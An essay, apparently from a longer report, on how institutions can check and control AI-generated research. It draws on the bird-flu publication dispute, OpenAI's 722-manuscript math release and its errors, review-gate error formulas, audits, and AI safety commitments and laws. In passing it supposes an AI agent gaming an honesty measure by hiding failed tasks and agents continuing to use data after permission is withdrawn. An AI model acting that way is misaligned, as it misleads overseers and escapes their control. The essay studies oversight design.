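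In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Public health researchers who needed the details were to get them separately. The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals held off publishing the papers. In January flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work.

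Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February saw no practical way to set up the planned system of separate access quickly, and favoured full publication after a delay. On 30 March the board changed its advice, voting unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. The board now thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also argued that international cooperation on flu depends on sharing information. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to favour that outcome. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

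The board had little left to control because the viruses already existed, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and referees had read the manuscripts. Removing the methods from the papers could have limited how many people knew them, but it would not have reduced the risk of an accident in the laboratories. Later US rules on risky biology put more weight on decisions made before funding.

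The case also shows that withholding part of a result takes preparation. Somebody has to decide who may see the missing part, vet those people and send them the material, and in 2012 nobody had a system for this. A company that already controls access to its files is better placed to do it, provided it settles the rules before it has to handle a dangerous result under a deadline.

### Seven hundred papers in a day

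OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raised the opposite problem because it contained more results than outsiders could absorb. The company put 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they form 372 families, each with a main result and any related arguments. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, and many of the papers run to more than 100 pages.

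Some results came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. At the time of the release, Hindustan Times reported formal proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, gave a figure of about 42% of the main results. OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs, which may explain the difference. On either count, most results had no formal proof, and OpenAI said that some of these might contain errors. It described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

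Within a day of publishing its math papers, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs.

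The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure is a minimum, not an error rate, because it counts only the faults found by the second day. Infobae, citing The Conversation, reports that some of the papers OpenAI corrected had errors that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

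Mowshowitz argues that the model must be checking its work well, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. This argument is persuasive for famous problems, which attract attention, but weaker for obscure ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Errors in such papers could go unnoticed for years.

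Machine checking has limits too. OpenAI published a Lean proof with its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one. A formal proof also cannot show whether a paper credits earlier work. Scientific American reports that Francesco Fournier-Facio complained about how OpenAI's publicity for a previous result credited such work. Checking is harder outside mathematics. No program can certify that a benchmark measures honesty, so most AI research has to rely on slower and less certain checks.

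### Waiting for the proof

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he was not surprised that one error spread through three papers. He thought OpenAI should have announced the machine-checked manuscripts first, Infobae reports. OpenAI has shown that this is possible. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, quotes the company's statement about a proof in Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics. The model produced the proof on 9 September, and OpenAI postponed its release until the Lean version was complete, 37 days later.

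Delays for checking are getting shorter. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November the company said it could do this in 30 hours. The case for publishing first and checking afterwards weakens as checking gets faster.

Holding a result back also has drawbacks, even if nobody outside has seen it. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out a result of their own because of a rumoured AI proof of a major problem in their field. They could not read or check that proof because it was being kept secret.

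OpenAI tried three ways of releasing results on 26 October. It published a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, without a review group. It also published a disproof of a long-standing hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems. A group that included two of the people who proposed the hypothesis examined this work, and they stressed that their involvement did not certify it. The 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof went only to five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before they released it.

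A day earlier, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, formed at OpenAI's prompting, had advised against choosing who sees results first. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* summarises the group's reasons: some researchers get an unfair head start, the company benefits from its reviewers' reputations, and it may pick people who are likely to be friendly. These are good reasons to publish a harmless proof openly, but they do not apply to a dangerous result, where the purpose is to limit access. For dangerous results, somebody outside the company should choose the recipients.

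Like the bird-flu board, the mathematicians can only advise. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group critical of the release, points out that the mathematicians' first recommendation was that companies not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that the association accuses OpenAI of ignoring this recommendation.

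### What a repository can refuse

Because OpenAI posted the manuscripts on GitHub, no outside editor or moderator had to accept them. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists normally post new work on arXiv, a public repository whose volunteer moderators check that a paper is suitable but do not referee it. arXiv's rules hold authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it, and forbid listing an AI system as an author.

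arXiv has tightened its rules as AI has made papers easier to write. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The section was receiving hundreds of them a month, and many reviews were little more than annotated lists of references. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped treating a university email address as enough to let a newcomer post. First-time authors now generally need an established author to vouch for them.

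These rules control volume and make a person answerable for each paper, but they do little to establish whether the paper is true. Elsewhere, papers are often published without even a simple check of their references. Retraction Watch describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers that found that about one in 277 published in early 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

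Companies could adopt the rule about vouching and require a named employee to sponsor each manuscript. If each employee could sponsor five a year, releasing 722 in a year would take 145 sponsors. A company with fewer sponsors would have to publish less or take longer to check the manuscripts.

### Retraction and combat assessment

A retraction is a public notice that people should no longer rely on a paper. Like combat assessment, it comes after the effect. The Pentagon's admission about the Kabul strike, 19 days later, could improve the next strike but could not help the Ahmadi family, and retracting a medical study does not reverse the treatments that doctors based on it. Unlike combat assessment, a retraction can also limit the original effect, because people may go on using a false result for years and may stop if the notice reaches them.

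Withdrawal after publication often comes late. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a study published in May 2025 that other authors cited hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it. An education journal took from May to November 2026 to withdraw an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were false or inaccurate, although anyone could have checked them in an afternoon. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) notes a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after submitting it.

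Many researchers keep citing papers after they have been retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited work after its retraction, and only 5.4% of them acknowledged the retraction. Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) found that researchers were still citing a clinical trial with falsified data 11 years after the journal retracted it. A citation does not prove that anyone relied on the finding, but a reader who sees no warning has no reason to doubt it. Retractions are also numerous, with more than 58,000 in Retraction Watch's database according to its *Weekend reads* (2025).

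Withdrawn work can also stay in use through AI models. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, Epoch AI expects published solutions to mathematical problems to end up in models' training data eventually. OpenAI keeps the earlier versions of its corrected manuscripts public, which helps people trace errors, but a future model may be trained on the faulty version without the correction notice.

Retraction can work much better inside a company. If the company records which projects adopt each result, software can find the projects that depend on a faulty result and block them the same day. Models already trained with a faulty method are harder to fix, because the company has to retrain or withdraw them and find out what people and other agents have done with their output.

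### Late knowledge, early effects

Like reviewers, the people who decide on adoption have the result in front of them, so adoption meets the first of the five conditions well if the approval covers a single model or program. Publication does not meet it well, because nobody can foresee everything that strangers will do with a finding. The decision to publish is justified only if the publisher could accept any likely use.

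Approvals are easier to keep current inside a company than in public, because a company can set a date when its adoption of a result expires, while a published paper stays on other people's computers. For the same reason, a correction is more likely to reach the people and agents who use the result if they work inside the company. A company can block a file, but a journal can only attach a notice that readers may miss.

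Refusal at this stage can keep a bad training method out of the next model, but it comes too late to prevent anything irreversible that happened during the research. The bird-flu board and the mathematicians' advisory group lacked the power to refuse. OpenAI had that power but stood to benefit from publishing.

OpenAI has changed what it takes responsibility for as its output has grown. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it published in August, said that OpenAI staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". Two months and 722 manuscripts later, the company warned readers that the unformalised results might be wrong and left much of the checking to them.

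## Testing whether the stages together amount to control

A flawed result has to get past several checks before anyone relies on it, and each check stops only some of the errors that reach it. A short formula estimates how many get past all of them:

share of errors that escape = b + (1 − b) × (1 − c₁d₁) × (1 − c₂d₂) × … × (1 − cₙdₙ)

Here c is a gate's coverage and d is its detection rate, the share of serious errors it catches in the items someone examines there. The variable b is the share of errors that every gate misses for a common reason, such as all the checks relying on the same faulty dataset.

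A gate that examines half of the results and catches 60% of the errors in them stops 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the errors that reach it and lets 70% through. An error escapes only if it passes every gate, so the formula multiplies the shares that get through. Multiplying is correct only if an error that gets past one gate is no more likely than others to get past the next. The errors in b don't meet this condition, so the formula leaves them out of the multiplication and counts them all as escaping.

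### Twenty errors a week

Suppose that the invented programme, with 20 serious errors in its 400 weekly results, catches 30% of errors at scoping, 50% in automated checks, 60% in human review and 40% in a final check at release. The automated checks remove errors in the same way as gates, though they are not strictly gates. All four rates are invented, and 60% is generous, since reviewers caught a third or fewer of the errors that researchers planted in medical papers.

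| Situation | Calculation | Share that escapes | Errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gate examines everything, b = 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 8.4% | 1.7 |
| Human review covers only 10% | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.94 × 0.6 | 19.7% | 3.9 |
| Human review covers 10%, and b = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.197 | 43.8% | 8.8 |

With full coverage, 14 of the 20 errors remain after scoping, 7 after the automated checks, 2.8 after human review and 1.7 after the release check. If the reviewers have time for only 40 of the 400 results, they stop 10% × 60% = 6% of the 7 errors that reach them. That leaves 6.6 errors, which the release check reduces to 3.9. If b is also 0.3, six of the 20 errors fall into a blind spot that all the gates share, and none of the gates stops them. With review still limited to 40 results, 2.8 of the other 14 errors also get through, which makes 8.8 in total.

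The formula can help managers decide what to fix first. With the shared blind spot, hiring five more reviewers would double the coverage of human review but reduce escaping errors only from 8.8 to 8.6 a week. Reducing b from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce them to 7.2. Adding a fifth gate that caught half of the ordinary errors but had the same blind spot would leave 7.4, and adding more such gates could not bring the total below 6. If the fifth gate instead used separate data and caught half of the errors both inside and outside the blind spot, 4.4 would escape.

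The value of b is the hardest to know. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms far more often than human reviewers do. This suggests that b is above zero where AI systems do most of the checking, but it doesn't show how large b is. The formula also leaves out any harm agents do during the research, because it counts only errors in results.

### Holes that line up

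In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

The formula doesn't account for this movement because it uses a fixed detection rate for each gate. Suppose that every second week, under deadline pressure, all four gates' detection rates fall to half their usual level, and in the weeks between they rise to one and a half times that level. The average rates are the same, but with full coverage and no shared blind spot, 18% of errors escape instead of 8.4%, nearly all of them in the bad weeks. A company that looked only at yearly averages for each gate would miss the increase.

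Reason also distinguishes active failures, which are unsafe acts by people working directly with the patient or system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that managers and designers built in earlier. Nearly all accidents involve both. A reviewer who overlooks test data that leaked into the training set commits an active failure. Assigning five people to review 400 results is a latent condition, and so is using one AI model for both the research and the checking. Auditors should look for latent conditions first, because a single one can weaken several gates and auditors can find it before anything goes wrong.

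### When another check makes people less careful

The obvious response to escaping errors is to add a check. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this can backfire. He was writing about calls to post more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, describes three ways in which, according to Sagan, extra protection can reduce safety:

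- A new component can introduce a fault that disables everything. An extra engine makes it less likely that an aircraft loses all its engines, but it also adds another place where a fire could start.
- People may take less care when they know that others have the same task, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- An organisation that feels safer may take greater risks, which he calls overcompensation.

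Each could happen in a research programme. An AI reviewer with permission to edit results could corrupt all of them, a tired human reviewer might skim a paper because someone will check it again at release, and managers might give agents wider access because there are already four checks.

Suppose the company adds a final sign-off that catches 20% of the errors that reach it. With full coverage and no shared blind spot, the number of errors that escape should fall from 1.7 to 1.3 a week. But if the people at scoping, review and release rely on the sign-off and each catch a quarter fewer errors, 2.4 a week will escape, and a drop of a tenth would be enough to cancel the benefit.

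Nobody knows how large the drop would be in practice. Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Infiltrators among the guards could make security worse, and shirking added to the problem, but overcompensation alone did not make adding guards backfire. The simulation kept the organisation's capacity to supervise guards fixed while their number grew, so the result partly follows from that assumption.

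Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on such choices. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches a higher peak effectiveness than in Sagan's version, and later declines but never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force soon approaches 100% effectiveness. Bunn adds that a larger force makes it possible to require two people for any critical task.

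Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to measure how a new gate affects the existing ones, not to avoid adding gates. An institution can also limit shirking by assigning the people at each gate different errors to look for, so that nobody can assume a colleague has already looked for them.

### Catching errors is not yet control

Even a programme that let no errors through could be out of control, because its agents might accurately answer questions that nobody wanted them to study. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. They begin with weapons but intend the conditions to apply to other autonomous systems too, such as self-driving cars.

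The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, and to still respond correctly if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. They illustrate it with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. The classifier seemed to work perfectly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

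The sample plan for a more honest small model could fail in the same way. If the model learned not to mention failed tasks, the agent's report of fewer false claims would be accurate, and an error check at a gate might find nothing wrong with it. But the agent would have tracked the measure rather than the honesty that people wanted.

An institution can test tracking by changing a reason the agents should respond to and checking whether they do. For example, managers could withdraw permission to use a dataset halfway through a run and time how long the agents, and any helpers they have started, continue to use it. Agents can meet the tracking condition without coping with every situation if the institution keeps them out of those they can't handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and cutting off an agent's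 internet access works in a similar way.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to Roorda's view that NATO's procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. They agree that a commander can control a strike from far away and well in advance, but they doubt that an official procedure makes the commander understand the weapon. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who writes that before using one, a general would have to consider, among other things, how well it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with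 its software. A signature on the order doesn't prove that a busy general has considered all this.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. In one of their examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. Similarly, in a research programme, the engineers who built an AI reviewer may know that it overlooks omissions, while the head of training adopts results believing that it checks everything.

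In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the more general difficulty as the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the outcome. Distributed control can make this worse, since every new gate involves more people and leaves each with a smaller part. In the invented programme, someone has to answer for the combined 8.8 errors a week, and the head of a single gate cannot do that.

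A company would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven by naming an executive who signs for everything, because they want people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame afterwards. A more serious objection to their account is that it doesn't settle whose reasons a system should follow. Agents that faithfully carried out an executive's harmful plan could pass both tests. The philosophers accept this, because they regard control as necessary for good conduct but not sufficient.

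### An audit in four parts

An institution can check its own gates, but an outside auditor would be more credible. The audit below combines the formula with the tracking and tracing requirements.

| Part | Good finding | Bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a result backwards | A named person at each gate can explain what they read and what would have made them refuse | Everyone assumed that somebody else had checked, or an agent made a choice that nobody noticed |
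| Plant errors | Most errors stop somewhere, and different gates miss different ones | The same errors pass every gate |
| Count refusals and reversals | Some refusals delayed work that managers wanted, and managers respected them | The gate refuses nothing all year, or managers overrule every refusal that would delay a launch |
| Ask who could remove each gate | Removing it takes a written reason, advance notice and the consent of someone outside the project | The project leader can switch it off, and nobody else would know |

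The auditor picks a result at random from those the company has adopted and follows the records back from the adoption decision through the review and the logs to the approved plan, the standing limits and the budget. Investigations of failed strikes also work backwards, but they start from a disaster, so they rarely examine bad decisions that turned out well. At each point in the records, the auditor interviews the person named, compares their account with the logs and applies the five conditions. An approval that took 40 seconds would break the chain, and so would one entered after an agent had already used the result.

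If 20 randomly chosen results are traced and all have unbroken chains, up to 14% of all adopted results could still have broken ones, at the 95% confidence level. Tracing 60 results and finding no broken chains would reduce this to about 5%.

To estimate the numbers in the formula, the auditor plants one error in each of 100 items and has all four gates examine every item. Each error needs to affect the item's plan, data, code and write-up so that every gate has something to find. With the invented rates and b = 0.3, scoping would catch about 21 of the 100 errors, the automated checks 35, human review 42 and the release check 28. These figures are lower than the rates in the formula because no gate catches the 30 errors in the blind spot. If the gates' misses were unrelated, about 21 errors would get past all four, but with the blind spot, about 36 would. An excess of 15 is unlikely to be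 chance, so it points to a common-cause failure.

This test has every item reviewed at every gate, so it does not measure coverage. The auditor therefore also has to slip flawed items into ordinary work without warning. Bunn recommends learning from mock attacks on nuclear sites, but points out that guards know when an exercise is under way and are probably less inclined to shirk during it. He also wants people independent of the guards to design the exercises.

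The auditor should keep a private register of the planted items and have software block anyone from adopting them. The best items to plant are real mistakes from agents' past work, since invented errors may be easier to spot. Some should be omissions, which the AI reviewers in Litvak's test had trouble catching.

A count of refusals means little without an expected number to compare it with. If human review covers 10% of results and the gates share no blind spot, about 7 serious errors a week remain when results reach the reviewers. The 40 results they examine each week contain 0.7 of these errors on average. If the reviewers detect 60% of the errors in the results they examine, they should refuse five or six results a quarter because of serious errors. A quarter with no such refusals would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If one occurs, the auditor can use the planted errors to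 help find out why.

A high number of refusals is not necessarily good, since reviewers who know that an auditor is counting can reject papers for trivial faults. Refusals are more informative when they require the company to give up something valuable, as when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The auditor should also count how often managers overrule a refusal, because a gate that they regularly overrule is only advisory. When the company withdraws an approval, the auditor should record how many hours the company took, after someone discovered the fault, to block every project that used the result.

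For the last part, the auditor lists everyone who could abolish each gate, exempt a project from it, replace its staff or relax its standard, and notes which of them would benefit if the work continued. A gate can also lose most of its effect without any formal change. If managers moved three of the five reviewers to other work, coverage would fall from 10% to 4%, although the company could still say that people review its results.

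### Who can take a gate away

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic gave heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation as its reasons.

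The promise could in principle have stopped Anthropic from training a whole model, but Anthropic was also free to delete the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer trust any AI laboratory's safety commitments.

In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, and leaving in place a promise it would not keep under pressure would have given false reassurance. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers risk reports and how to select outside reviewers. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May, when version 3.3 took effect. Revising rules for a fast-changing technology is reasonable, but an auditor then has to establish which version applied on the day of each decision.

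Outside evaluators can reduce a company's power to judge itself. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing the redacted content.

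Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has also promised to embed evaluators.

People with their own access to the evidence may notice what everyone inside the company overlooks, which would lower b. But they can only publish a warning, not stop the work, so they are not a gate. Anthropic also chose them, and its redactions made METR's November assessment harder to check. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "Six people cannot audit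 a frontier AI lab". METR could partly answer this objection about coverage by reporting which areas its staff did not examine.

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord calls for outside auditors across more of the industry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

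Four layers resemble Reason's slices, but a board committee adds little independent information if it only reads an auditor's report that relies on the company's own logs. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date to review compliance, so it is too early to judge whether the accord works. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that a federal task force Trump announced on 4 October was given 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which makes its report due at about the beginning of February.

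Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes it as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The audits apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a safety framework that covers risks from its internal use of models as well as from public release. Internal use matters for automated research because a company may never release its research agents.

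National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the full audit reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public will get redacted summaries. A ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028.

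OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work. TechNet has a point, because two auditors without a shared standard may disagree as often as two conference committees do. But the state could reduce the problem by asking auditors for measurable results, such as how many planted errors each gate caught.

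A company cannot drop the Illinois audit the way Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $3 million. But the auditors check whether a company follows a framework that the company writes and may revise, as long as it publishes material changes within 30 days. So a company could drop a voluntary promise to pause and still pass its next audit.
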